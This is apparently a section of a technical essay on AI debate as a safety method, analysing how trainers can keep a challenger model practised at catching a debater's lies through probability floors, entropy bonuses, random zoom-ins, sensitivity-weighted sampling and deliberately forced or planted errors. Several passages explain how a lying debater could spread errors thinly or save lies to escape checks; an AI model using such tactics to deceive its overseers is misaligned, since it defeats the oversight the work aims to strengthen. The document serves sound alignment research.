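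Fudenberg and Levine (2003), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, studied players who know they can learn by experimenting and are patient enough to do so. Their example comes from the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. The law relied on a false belief that the river was more likely to drown the guilty.

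In their model, a suspect decides whether to commit a crime, and an accuser then decides whether to name the culprit or an innocent person. Young suspects try a few crimes, are punished and stop. The accuser acts only after a crime, so when crime is rare he has little use for learning what happens if he accuses an innocent person. He never tries it, so he never discovers that the river is as likely to drown the innocent as the guilty. By contrast, a belief that lightning strikes criminals would not last, because every young suspect could test it by committing one crime.

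Debate has a similar order of moves, with a lie in place of the crime, a challenge in place of the accusation and the judge in place of the river. Like the accuser, Bob acts only after an offence, so he gets no practice when deterrence works.

Patient players learn what follows directly from their own departures from equilibrium, so the theory also implies that the longest-lasting errors should be false beliefs about events two or more steps off the path. In games with at most two moves on any path, and no ties between a player's own choices, the stable outcomes are exactly the subgame-perfect ones. This can fail with three moves. Suppose three players in turn may stop the game or pass. Whoever stops gets 1 and the others get nothing, but everyone gets 2 if all three pass. The last player would pass. But if the second player wrongly expects him to stop, she will stop and never see that he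 would have passed. The first player then has good reason to stop too, because he would get nothing by passing.

A recursive debate may have dozens of moves. If Alice experiments, she would soon learn that Bob challenges her lies, but she might never learn that a particular defence, several exchanges later, would defeat his challenge. Her honesty would then depend on her not having found that defence. The theorem covers only games in which each player moves at most once on any path, so it applies to debate only by analogy. Ordinary reinforcement learning also doesn't plan experiments for their long-term value, as these patient players do, so the trainer has to supply those experiments.

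### Three ways to keep rare moves alive

The simplest method is epsilon-greedy exploration. At each decision, the model makes the move it currently rates highest with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of its n moves at random. Every move then has a probability of at least ε/n.

A probability floor sets the minimum for each move directly. If the model would choose move m with probability p(m), the trainer instead samples it with probability

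p̂(m) = ε + (1 − nε)p(m).

This is Selten's perturbed game with a fixed tremble, except that the model still has to learn to play it. In the running example, a minimum probability of lying keeps *a* at or above ε, so Bob always has some lies to practise on.

If Bob forgets, the floor must be high enough that he learns faster than he forgets. Assuming, as above, that a tenth of what he learns from each honest answer carries over to lies, the break-even floor is 1.4 percent. A floor of 1 percent therefore slows his decline without stopping it, while a floor of 2 percent reverses it.

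The trainer also has to assign credit correctly. If Alice wins with a lie that the floor made her tell, a simple update would treat the lie as her own choice. The correct update uses the probability with which the trainer sampled the move, and multiplies the usual change by

(1 − nε)p(m) / p̂(m).

If Alice has two moves, each with a minimum probability of 1 percent, and would choose to lie in only 1 of 10,000 debates, this factor is about 0.01. A forced lie therefore barely changes her own tendency to lie, while Bob's learning from his reply is not reduced.

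Entropy regularisation is a softer method. The trainer adds τ times the entropy to the reward, where entropy measures how evenly a player spreads probability over the available moves. The best strategy gives each move a probability proportional to exp(Q(m)/τ), where Q(m) is the move's expected reward. This probability never reaches zero, but it shrinks exponentially as Q(m) falls. This resembles proper equilibrium, in which worse mistakes are also less likely.

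That pattern is awkward for debate, because the better Bob deters lies, the more reward a liar loses by lying and the fewer lies he sees. If both players in the running example receive the bonus, they settle at the following rates.

| Bonus weight τ | Alice lies | Bob challenges an honest answer | Bob challenges a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4% | 38% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.19% | 27% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.0005% | 12% | over 99.99% |

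A pointless challenge lowers Bob's reward by only 0.1, while a lie lowers Alice's by about 0.6, so the bonus produces many pointless challenges but few lies. If the bonus is large enough to make Alice lie in 4 percent of debates, Bob challenges more than a third of honest answers. The bonus also changes the model itself, so Alice would still lie occasionally after training, whereas a trainer can switch off a minimum probability imposed from outside the model.

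### When learning with trembles finds the right plan

Whether exploration teaches Bob to challenge depends on how he uses what he observes. Jehiel and Samet's *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation* (2000) analyses players who keep one number for each move and usually choose the move with the highest number. The players don't need to know anything else about the game, not even how many opponents they have.

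In the simplest version, a move's number is the payoff the player got when she last used it. If the only payoffs are winning and losing, a player who has a winning strategy will, with probability 1, eventually win every time, but she may not learn that strategy. In one of the paper's examples, the player can choose a safe move that always wins or a risky one that loses if her opponent replies correctly. If he never does, she has a 50% chance of playing the risky move forever. Similarly, an unchallenged lie in debate can look as good as the truth.

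Exploration alone doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, a single player can take a payoff of 2 or continue to a choice between 10 and −10. She knows that 10 is better, but explores with a small probability. After one exploratory move gives her −10, she blames the decision to continue and takes the 2 until she explores again and learns that continuing was fine. In the long run she receives 10 and 2 half the time each, however rarely she explores.

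Remembering each move's average payoff instead of its latest payoff fixes this. If she continues and then slips with probability δ, her average payoff is 10 − 20δ, which is more than 2 for any δ below 0.4.

Jehiel and Samet prove that exploration and averaging together are enough for players to learn the subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that every player uses them, the game is finite, everyone sees all earlier moves, and there is only one such equilibrium. If the exploration rate is small enough, then with probability 1 every player eventually favours the equilibrium move at every position, including off-path ones, and from then on departs from it only to explore. A player who learns this way against opponents who don't is assured only of the payoff she could guarantee against anyone.

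The running example meets these conditions, so a Bob who recognises lies would learn to challenge all of them. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence. Suppose exploration leads Alice to lie in 1 percent of debates, and leads Bob, who at first lets lies stand, to challenge 1 percent of them. His first successful challenge would then take about 10,000 debates on average.

The larger obstacle is that the learner keeps a separate number for each move at each position. Jehiel and Samet point out that almost every chess position after the first few moves has occurred only once in recorded games, and they suggest grouping similar positions together. A language model does this implicitly when it applies what it learned in one debate to others, but the theorem doesn't cover such a learner. Generalisation makes it feasible to learn from rare lies, but it also means that lessons from honest answers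 can weaken Bob's response to lies.

### Probability floors in poker

The best measurements of what a floor achieves come from card games. *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2017) added floors to counterfactual regret minimisation, a method behind several strong poker programs. For each move at a decision point, the program keeps a running total, called the move's regret, of how much better that move would have done than the program's actual play. It then chooses among moves in proportion to their positive regrets. With a floor, the program first gives every move its minimum probability, then divides the rest in proportion to the positive regrets.

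Farina and colleagues tested this with six-card and ten-card decks in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with one private card for each player, one shared card and two rounds of betting. They computed the usual measure, distance from a Nash equilibrium, and also the largest regret at any decision point, assuming play had reached it. A program that plays well only at the decision points reached in equilibrium can have a distance of zero and still have very large regret elsewhere.

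That is roughly what happened. In the larger game, two leading methods without a floor had a worst-case regret about a hundred times that of the method with a floor. A player could lose at most 23 chips at one decision in either game, and Farina and colleagues judged the methods without a floor poor even by that standard. The floor hardly slowed progress towards equilibrium until the forced moves prevented any further improvement.

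Farina and colleagues tried minimum probabilities from 0.1 to 0.001 for each move and got the best results between 0.005 and 0.01. At 0.1 and 0.05, the forced moves themselves caused a lot of regret. At 0.001, the program took a long time to learn what to do in rarely reached positions.

These figures don't transfer directly to debate, but the reason for the trade-off does. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* that regrets at a position shrink as the probability that the opponent lets play reach it falls. In a game with d moves, a floor of ε may leave some positions with a probability as low as ε^d. With a floor of 1 percent, a position that requires three separate slips arises once in a million games. A floor on lying would therefore give Bob regular practice against a lie that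 Alice then defends well, because her defence requires no further slips, but almost none against a lie followed by two more unlikely moves.

### Reaching the limit with the final strategy

The guarantees of regret minimisation generally apply to the average of all the strategies used during the run, while the current strategy may keep cycling. Anyone training a neural network who wants to use the final Alice therefore needs last-iterate convergence, meaning that the latest strategy itself approaches equilibrium.

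Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria*, gave the first iterative method with a proof that its latest strategy converges to an exact extensive-form perfect equilibrium. The method combines a minimum probability for every move with a form of entropy regularisation. The minimum makes every position reachable, and the regularisation ensures that each perturbed game has a single equilibrium, which changes smoothly as the method reduces the minimum and the regularisation towards zero.

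The order in which the trembles and the regularisation vanish matters. Bernasconi and colleagues prove this with a small game in which the players move simultaneously. Alice has one move that is always worse than another. Bob has two moves that do equally well unless Alice makes her bad move, in which case he loses 0.6 with one and 0.2 with the other. Perfection requires him to avoid the move that loses more. But if the trembles vanish first, only the entropy bonus affects his choice between the two, and he plays them equally often because the bonus favours spreading probability evenly. To prevent this, the weight on the regularisation has to fall below a sufficiently high power of ε.

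In debate, the same danger arises when Bob can't tell a lie from an honest answer, so he has to make one choice for both cases. He gets the entropy bonus for random behaviour in every debate, but he benefits from choosing well only in the few where Alice has lied. A trainer who gradually reduces exploration should therefore have Alice continue to lie sometimes until after the entropy bonus has become negligible.

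Bernasconi and colleagues tested their method on Leduc, the even simpler Kuhn poker, and Goofspiel, a card game based on bidding. Averaged over all decision points, its regret was orders of magnitude lower than that of standard methods for finding Nash equilibria. It also did better than a version with a fixed minimum probability of 0.01 or 0.001 and no regularisation. It came closer to Nash equilibrium than both competitors in Kuhn poker and roughly matched the better one in Leduc. In Goofspiel it ended up farther from equilibrium than both, so its better off-path play came with somewhat worse play on the path.

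Ren and colleagues lower the floor at a pace set by the program's progress. Their method divides each regret by the probability that the opponent lets play reach the position, which removes the weighting that makes rare positions look unimportant. When the largest adjusted regret drops below a threshold, the program lowers both the floor and the threshold. The floor started at 0.1 in most of the games and ended at 0.001 or less in all of them.

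In the same games, with a fixed floor of 0.1, the adjusted regrets fell quickly but the strategy remained easy to exploit. With a floor of 0.001, the regrets fell more slowly, and in a small version of Goofspiel they didn't fall at all. A floor of 0.01 was the best fixed compromise, but the falling floor did better than any fixed one. In the largest version of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with 24,576 decision points, the worst adjusted regret fell below 10^−10.

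This suggests that a debate trainer could begin with frequent lies and make them rarer only while Bob remains good at answering them. The trainer would have to measure his success rate against lies separately, because his overall reward hardly depends on it.

All these experiments used games small enough for the program to examine the whole tree repeatedly. A debate trainer samples only one path at a time, and there is less evidence for that setting. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025) reports that perturbing the payoffs consistently improved the latest strategy when programs learned from sampled play. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) studies a method closer to how trainers update language models. The method combines regularisation with a minimum probability for each player's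 sequences of moves, and the paper proves that at least one strategy in the run comes close to the regularised equilibrium. That strategy may not be the last one, and an equilibrium with a fixed minimum probability and fixed regularisation only approximates a perfect equilibrium.

### How much a floor disturbs debate

The cost of a floor grows with the length of the debate. If each of ten moves has a 1 percent chance of being replaced by an unintended one, the chance that at least one replacement occurs is

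1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096,

or about 10 percent. At 5 percent per move, it is 40 percent.

These figures apply to the total chance of a slip at each decision. The poker experiments instead set the floor for each available option, so the total chance of a slip grows with the number of options. With ten options, a floor of 1 percent each gives a 9 percent chance that the debater makes an unintended move.

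| Floor | Disturbed debates if the floor is the total for each decision | Disturbed debates if it applies to each of ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 10% | 61% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.7% |

A disturbed debate can still be useful, because it may contain the lie that Bob needs to practise on. But an honest Alice can lose because of a random slip, which makes her reward less reliable, and Bob's own slips can ruin a challenge that he began correctly. In the 20-level debate of the previous section, where any wrong turn lets the lie go undetected, lying becomes profitable once the tremble exceeds 9.3 percent. The trainer can avoid much of this problem by applying the floor only to Alice's choice of whether to lie and Bob's choice of whether to challenge, and leaving the rest of the debate to learned play.

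### What counts as a move

Poker has a short list of moves, and each is a meaningful choice. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a trainer who applied the minimum probability to tokens would get stray words instead of mistaken moves.

Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and must give each one a probability of at least one in a million. These minimums add up to 10 percent, so a message of 200 tokens would contain about 20 random ones. The judge could reject such gibberish without Bob's help. A much lower minimum would produce an occasional misplaced word. Bob might learn to point out typing errors, but that would do little to prepare him to challenge a persuasive falsehood.

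A random token would occasionally change the meaning of a claim. In the prime-counting debate, it might turn "two primes from 8 to 15" into "three". To lie strategically, Alice would also have to support the false number with sub-claims that add up to it and put the error where Bob is least likely to look. After a random slip, the model may instead correct itself in the next sentence.

An entropy bonus on tokens has a related weakness, because it mainly rewards variety in wording. If Alice chooses evenly among 1,000 ways to phrase the same honest answer, the entropy of her message is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If she also lies in 1 percent of debates, with just as many phrasings, the entropy rises by only 0.06, so the bonus can be almost at its maximum even if she never lies.

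The minimum probability therefore has to apply to moves that matter to the argument, such as "lie", "let the answer stand" or "challenge sub-claim 3". The trainer lists the moves available at a position, asks the model for its probability of making each one, and raises any probability below the minimum to that minimum. The trainer then draws a move from this adjusted distribution and instructs the model to carry it out as well as it can. The trainer adds no randomness to the model's choice of words, so the deviation is deliberate and coherent even though the move was drawn at random.

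Some of these moves are much easier to impose than others. A simple program can number Alice's sub-claims and tell Bob to challenge the third, whether or not it is true. Making Alice lie is harder, because she has to know which answers are false and defend a false one as well as she would if she had chosen it to win.

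## Choosing at random which sub-claim to examine

A trainer who forces Bob to zoom in must also decide which sub-claim he examines. An early set of debate rules left that choice open, although it required the judge to draw conclusions from disputes that never took place.

### Objections that nobody debates

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules they developed for debates between people at OpenAI. In each round, a debater supports a claim with two to four shorter claims, and the opponent raises objections. Both debaters do both, but this description follows only Alice's argument and Bob's objections. Alice concedes or contests each objection, and any she concedes become part of her argument. Only one of the contested objections can become the subject of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate. When no contested objection is left, or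 the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides whether the claim at issue is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it.

If the debate ends early because Alice has conceded every objection, the rules require the judge to assume that he would more likely than not have accepted each one if the debaters had argued about it. He should also assume that Bob has not overlooked any obvious objection.

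Both assumptions concern debates that did not happen, so they depend on off-path play. A concession is good evidence only if Alice can predict how the dispute would have gone, and she can learn that only by contesting similar objections. If she learns to always concede a certain kind of objection, training stops producing the debates that would show whether she is right to do so. Likewise, Bob's silence about a sub-claim is evidence for it only while he still looks for flaws.

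Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that the instruction was wrong even for skilled debaters, because skilled debaters concede strategically. A dishonest debater with a 10 percent chance of winning gains by raising any objection that would succeed more than 10 percent of the time. Suppose Bob is dishonest and his objection would succeed 30 percent of the time. If Alice contests it, the whole debate depends on it and she wins 70 percent of the time. If conceding leaves her with an 80 percent chance of winning, she concedes, and the judge wrongly assumes that the objection was probably sound.

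Random selection would let the trainer measure what the judge now has to assume. The trainer could pick 5 percent of conceded objections at random and make the debaters argue about them anyway. If the judge then accepts 40 percent of these objections, the trainer can put that figure in the instruction. Forcing debate on sub-claims that drew no objection would test the judge's other assumption in the same way.

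A random draw could also decide which contested objection goes forward. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose, as a deliberately pessimistic test. This was possible because they knew which debater was dishonest, but a trainer usually doesn't. Suppose Bob raises three objections to a false answer and only one of them exposes the flaw. If a dishonest Alice could choose, she would contest all three and pursue a harmless one. A capable Bob would choose the damaging one. A random draw would pick it one time in three. The draw prevents a dishonest debater from controlling the choice, but it also makes no use of what Bob knows about which objection matters.

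### Zooming in blind

The waste grows quickly with depth. In the prime-counting debate, Bob exposed the lie by choosing the range with the error four times in a row. If he had tossed a coin each time, he would have reached the false leaf in one debate out of 16.

In general, suppose that a false answer rests on a single false leaf in a debate tree of width q and depth d. Exactly one sub-claim is then false at each level on the way to that leaf, and a blind choice finds it with probability 1/q. The hit rate, the probability that the challenge ends at a sub-claim the judge can see is false, is therefore

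h = q^(−d).

With four sub-claims per claim and three levels, h is 1/64.

A random challenge is more likely to find an error when the lie contains more of them. If two of the four sub-claims are false at every level, a random choice picks a false one half the time, and h rises to 1/8. Barnes and colleagues make the same point about errors scattered through a long calculation. Each random choice between two halves discards about half of the remaining errors, so the challenger will probably miss them all if the number of choices is much larger than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors.

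### How often a blind Bob must challenge

So far, the Bob of the running example has recognised lies and left honest answers alone. Suppose instead that he can't tell them apart, so he challenges every answer with the same probability c. With the same payoffs as before, Alice averages

0.8 + 0.1c for honesty and 0.9 − 0.7hc for a lie.

Honesty is at least as good as lying when

c ≥ 1/(1 + 7h).

The table applies this to a tree with three levels.

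| Chance of choosing a false sub-claim at each level | Hit rate h | Lowest challenge rate that deters lies | What a lie costs Alice if Bob challenges every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.70 |
| 3/4 | 27/64 | 25% | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 53% | 0.09 |
| 1/4 | 1/64 | 90% | 0.01 |

Economists use a similar formula for tax audits and arms control. In the inspection game that Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) describe in *Inspection and crime prevention*, an inspection catches a violator with probability λ. A violator gains l if he escapes and pays a fine f if he is caught. The inspector's equilibrium rate is

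l / (λ(l + f)).

In the running example this rate is 1/(7h), the same as we found earlier for a Bob who challenges only lies. The formula for the blind Bob has an extra 1 in the denominator because he also challenges honest answers, and Alice gains 0.1 each time an honest answer survives a challenge.

This is why blind challenges can deter lies at any positive hit rate in the example. But the result is fragile when h is small, because it assumes that a surviving lie earns exactly as much from the judge as a surviving truth. At h = 1/64, if a surviving lie earned 0.912 instead of 0.9, Alice would do better by lying even if Bob challenged every answer.

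### Why the trainer has to impose the rate

A blind Bob would not choose these rates while Alice was honest. If she lies with probability a, a challenge gains him 0.7h on average when she has lied and costs him 0.1 when she hasn't. He benefits from challenging only if

a > 1/(1 + 7h),

which is the same threshold as before. In equilibrium, Bob therefore challenges at this rate and Alice lies at this rate. Even if every challenge to a lie hits, she lies in one debate out of eight, and at h = 1/64 she lies in 90 percent of them. The earlier finding that Alice is honest in every equilibrium depended on Bob's ability to recognise lies.

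A forced zoom-in removes the problem because the trainer commits to the rate in advance. At h = 1, a forced rate of 15 percent gives Alice 0.815 for honesty and 0.795 for a lie, so she does better by being honest, whatever Bob would have preferred.

Inspection games show the same effect of commitment. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods and an opponent who can count the inspections used. If neither side commits, both randomise, and the opponent breaks the law with positive probability. If the inspector commits to the same random schedule, the opponent obeys the law as long as inspections remain.

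Once the inspector has no inspections left, the opponent violates freely. So if there is one inspection for two periods, and the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from an undetected one, the inspector should use the inspection in the first period only a third of the time. A debate protocol that allows only one forced zoom-in per debate has the same weakness, because Alice can save her lies for the rounds after the zoom-in. The trainer can avoid this by forcing a zoom-in at each level with a fixed probability, independently of the other levels.

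### When random zoom-ins deter and when they only teach

Whether random zoom-ins alone deter lies depends mainly on the hit rate, h. They can in shallow trees, or when a false conclusion requires many false sub-claims, but in deep trees where every sub-claim matters, the incentive to be honest is too weak to rely on. Even if Bob challenges every answer, lying lowers Alice's win rate by only 0.0875 at h = 1/8 and 0.011 at h = 1/64. It would take about 130 honest debates and 130 dishonest ones for this difference to reach two standard errors in the first case, and about 6,300 of each in the second.

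Random zoom-ins can still teach Bob where to look. When a random path reaches a false leaf, he wins, and training makes him more likely to choose similar sub-claims again. These improvements compound over the levels, so raising his chance of a correct choice from 1/4 to 1/2 at each of three levels multiplies his chance of reaching the false leaf by eight and lowers the necessary challenge rate from 90 to 53 percent.

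The trainer also doesn't have to randomise every level. If the protocol draws only the first of the three sub-claims at random, and Bob chooses each of the other two correctly 90 percent of the time, the hit rate is 1/4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 20 percent. Bob explores branches that he would otherwise ignore, and he still uses his skill on the rest of the path.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* gives some idea of how much better a deliberate choice can be than a random one. A small classifier, acting as the judge, had to identify a handwritten digit from 4 of the image's 36 cells. It was right 60.59 percent of the time with random cells and 99.24 percent with ideally chosen ones. The cells were pieces of evidence rather than sub-claims, and the ideal ones were chosen to help the judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a trained Bob would choose sub-claims as well.

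This training does not work while Alice is always honest, so random zoom-ins meant to teach Bob must be combined with a source of lies.

### Drawing sub-claims according to their importance

A uniform draw ignores the structure of the argument. Li and colleagues designed a protocol that takes the structure into account and rejects arguments that are too fragile for random checks. Besides the usual rule for combining sub-claims, everyone agrees on a limit ρ before the debate. Alice then answers the original question with yes or no. Each level has three steps:

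1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and states whether each is true. If the rule applied to her answers does not give the answer she is defending, she loses immediately.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses immediately.
3. Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on it.

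After d levels, the judge answers the question at the leaf. Alice wins if her answer agrees with his.

The measure in step 2 is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims such that reversing Alice's answers to all of them, and to no others, would reverse the conclusion. To find the sensitivity, Bob gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more and solves

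maximise Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every sub-claim i.

The sensitivity is the largest possible total, and it measures how thinly a liar can spread her errors. If the total is 4 and she picks each block B with probability w_B/4, each sub-claim is false with probability at most 1/4, but the conclusion is always false.

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear. Every such problem has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. The dual here describes the checker's side. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i of zero or more and solves

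minimise Σ_i t_i, subject to Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

He then draws sub-claim i with probability

p_i = t_i / Σ_j t_j.

Suppose a conclusion requires all four of its sub-claims, and Alice says all four are true. One error is enough to overturn the conclusion, so each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself. Each block can have weight 1, for a total of 4. In the dual, each t_i must be at least 1, so the smallest total is also 4. Bob therefore draws each sub-claim with probability 1/4.

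Now suppose that the conclusion holds if at least three of the four sub-claims are true, and Alice again says that all four are. If the conclusion is false, at least two of her answers must be wrong. The smallest sensitive blocks are the six pairs. Each sub-claim belongs to three pairs, so each pair can have weight 1/3, for a total of 2. In the dual, a weight of 1/2 on each sub-claim also gives a total of 2. Bob still draws each sub-claim with probability 1/4, but when the conclusion is false, he now draws a false sub-claim at least half the time.

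The sensitivity depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule.

| What the conclusion requires | Alice's answers | Fewest errors that overturn the conclusion | Sensitivity | Bob's draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sub-claims | All true | Any one | 4 | 1/4 each |
| All four sub-claims | Three true, one false | The one she calls false | 1 | Always the one she calls false |
| Three of four | All true | Any two | 2 | 1/4 each |
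| Three of four | Three true, one false | Any one of the three she calls true | 3 | 1/3 each for those three |

In the second row, Alice argues that the conclusion is false because one necessary sub-claim is false. If she is wrong about the conclusion, she must be wrong about that sub-claim, so Bob doesn't need to check any other.

Unequal probabilities help when some sub-claims matter more than others. Suppose a conclusion requires sub-claim 1 and at least one of sub-claims 2 and 3, and Alice calls all three true. The conclusion fails if 1 is false, or if 2 and 3 are both false. The sensitivity is 2, and Bob can draw one sub-claim to examine, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the conclusion fails, he has at least an even chance of drawing a false sub-claim. A uniform draw would expose an error in sub-claim 1 only a third of the time.

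### Why every lie risks exposure

The proof starts with a false answer and works down the tree. Suppose Alice is defending a false answer and has passed both checks. Let B be the set of sub-claims she gets wrong. B can't be empty, because correct answers to every sub-claim would have produced the correct conclusion. Reversing her answers in B would make all her answers correct and therefore reverse the conclusion, so B is a sensitive block.

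The dual's constraints give every sensitive block a total weight of at least 1. Alice passed the sensitivity test, so the weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore draws a sub-claim in B with probability

Σ_{i in B} t_i / Σ_j t_j ≥ 1/ρ.

If he does, Alice has to defend a false answer at the next level, where the same argument applies. She can't escape by choosing a different decomposition there, because the bound holds for any decomposition that passes the checks. After d levels, the probability that she is still defending a false answer, or has already lost, is at least

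ρ^(−d).

At a leaf, the judge contradicts the false answer, and the debater who gave it loses. With three levels, the probability that random choices lead to a false answer at a leaf is at least 1/64 if every conclusion requires all four sub-claims, and at least 1/8 if three of four are enough. These are the hit rates from the earlier table, so a single debate deters lies in the running example only if the trainer forces challenges at a rate of at least 90 percent in the first case and 53 percent in the second.

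Repeating the debate raises the chance of exposure. The probability that a lie survives R independent debates is at most

(1 − ρ^(−d))^R.

Reducing the chance of missing a lie to below 1 percent takes 35 debates when ρ^d is 8, and 293 when ρ^d is 64. Li and colleagues state that, for a question of length n, O(ρ^d log n) repetitions are enough to make this chance shrink at least as fast as a chosen power of 1/n.

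This assumes that a single loss is enough to reject Alice's answer. An honest Alice never loses in the mathematical model, but human judges make mistakes. If the judge misjudges 1 percent of leaves, she loses at least one of 35 debates about 30 percent of the time and at least one of 293 about 95 percent of the time. A trainer would have to compare loss rates instead. An honest Alice would lose 1 percent of debates, while a liar would lose at least 13 percent when ρ^d is 8 but possibly only 2.5 percent when ρ^d is 64.

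### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They treat human judgement as a black box, meaning that the debaters and the judge can learn what it says about a question only by asking. Suppose that the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step of the tree and that no two leaves pose the same question. A checker who must be right with probability at least 1 − δ, whether Alice's answer is true or false, then has to ask at least

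(1 − 2δ)ρ^d

questions. For 90 percent reliability, that means at least 7 questions when ρ^d is 8 and 52 when it is 64.

The proof uses the liar's side of the linear program. A liar can spread errors through the tree so thinly that a checker who asks m questions has at most an mρ^(−d) chance of encountering one. If he encounters none, he gets exactly the same answers as he would for a true claim, so he can't tell whether the claim is true or false. The bound holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the whole tree.

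The count includes Bob's questions about what people would judge true. A trained Bob may already have a good idea of which claims people would reject, which the model doesn't account for. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could beat the bound by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. The lower bound therefore limits random checking, but it doesn't show that training Bob to find flaws is pointless.

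### A threat that does not depend on Bob's skill

If Alice can answer all the sub-claims correctly and find a decomposition within the limit, she wins every debate under this protocol by being honest, whatever Bob does. Honesty is then a dominant strategy for her, meaning that no other strategy does better against any opponent. This holds for each question separately.

Li and colleagues say that following the protocol is a dominant strategy for Bob too, since with enough repetitions he is almost certain to expose any lie. This isn't strictly true in a single debate, because if Bob could see the flaw, he would do better by choosing it directly. For deterrence, it matters more that he can follow the protocol without seeing the flaw, using only the rule for combining sub-claims and the answers Alice has given. By contrast, prover-estimator debate, the earlier protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues,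 guarantees honesty only in a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob finds a best response to it.

The protocol doesn't by itself give Bob a reason to keep following it. When Alice is honest he loses every debate, so his rewards are the same whether he draws sub-claims correctly or always picks the first one. Training could let this behaviour drift just as it lets other unused skills drift. But the sensitivity test and the draw are calculations, and an ordinary program can do both. Alice then faces the same risk of exposure after a million honest debates as she did at the start. (The calculation itself can be large, since q sub-claims have up to 2^q possible blocks, but symmetric rules such as majority voting have simple solutions.)

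If a program makes the draw, a trainer may not need Bob. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies a single AI that has to prove the result of a long computation involving many human judgements. The paper calls the computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction φ of those judgements change. A false result then requires more than a fraction φ of the judgements to be wrong, so each random check has a better than φ chance of finding an error, and a number of checks proportional to 1/φ is enough. The AI also has to prove, by answering a series of questions, that the rest of the computation follows from the judgements.

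Li and colleagues point out that this robustness condition is a special case of low sensitivity in which all the judgements have equal weight. The two methods still suit different problems, because Chen and colleagues' method requires an explicit description of the whole computation in advance, while recursive debate lets Alice develop her argument as the debate proceeds.

Neither method works well for arguments that depend on every step. If a conclusion requires all q sub-claims at every level, ρ^d equals q^d, the number of leaves, so random checking has no advantage over examining the whole tree. The same problem affects narrow majorities. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do, at least 17 of those must be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she says that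 50 do, a single error overturns it and the sensitivity is 50. With a sensitivity limit of 4, she would lose the second debate even if all 50 papers were sound.

Chen and colleagues suggest building in redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against isolated mistakes in judgement, but it can't make a step of a mathematical proof optional. For arguments that need every step, a low limit rejects honest answers, and a high one makes lies unlikely to be exposed in any single debate. Effective deterrence still depends on Bob being able to recognise the false step.

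## Forced lies, assigned sides and planted errors

When Alice is honest, the trainer has to supply the lies that Bob practises on, either by making her defend a falsehood or by planting one in her argument. Each forced lie is a tremble, but the trainer chooses it deliberately and so has information about it that Bob and the judge lack.

### Three ways to force a lie

The trainer can make a debater defend a falsehood by assigning Alice and Bob incompatible answers to the same question. At least one of the answers must be wrong, even if the trainer doesn't know which. To check whether the right debater won, the trainer needs an answer key. The key covers only the final answer, so if Alice defended the wrong one and lost, it doesn't show whether Bob found the flaw in her argument or simply made a better case for his own answer.

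Alternatively, the trainer can prompt Alice to make a subtle error. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, randomly assigned a model a "helpful" or "sneaky" role for each school mathematics problem. In the sneaky role, the model earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced a smaller model. A model in this role writes its whole solution around the error, so Bob has to look for the error in a coherent argument, as he would if Alice had chosen to lie. But a model that tries to be wrong may still reach the right answer, so Kirchner and colleagues checked each final answer against a known one. A wrong final answer shows that the solution contains an error, but doesn't show where it is.

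The trainer learns most by planting an error at a known place in a sound argument. In the prime-counting debate, a program could mark 15 as prime. To keep the sums consistent, it would also add one to the counts for 14–15, 12–15, 8–15 and the whole range. The trainer then knows the right choice at each of Bob's four zoom-ins and can reward each separately. This helps most in large trees. With four sub-claims per claim and three levels, a Bob who chooses at random needs 64 lies on average to get his first win, but one lie with a labelled path gives him feedback on up to three choices.

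| Method | What the trainer knows | What Bob can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a wrong answer | Which answer is false, given an answer key | To argue against a whole position |
| Prompting for a subtle error | That the solution is wrong, given an answer key | To search a coherent argument for a flaw |
| Planting an error | Where the error is and what the sound step was | Which sub-claim to choose at each level |

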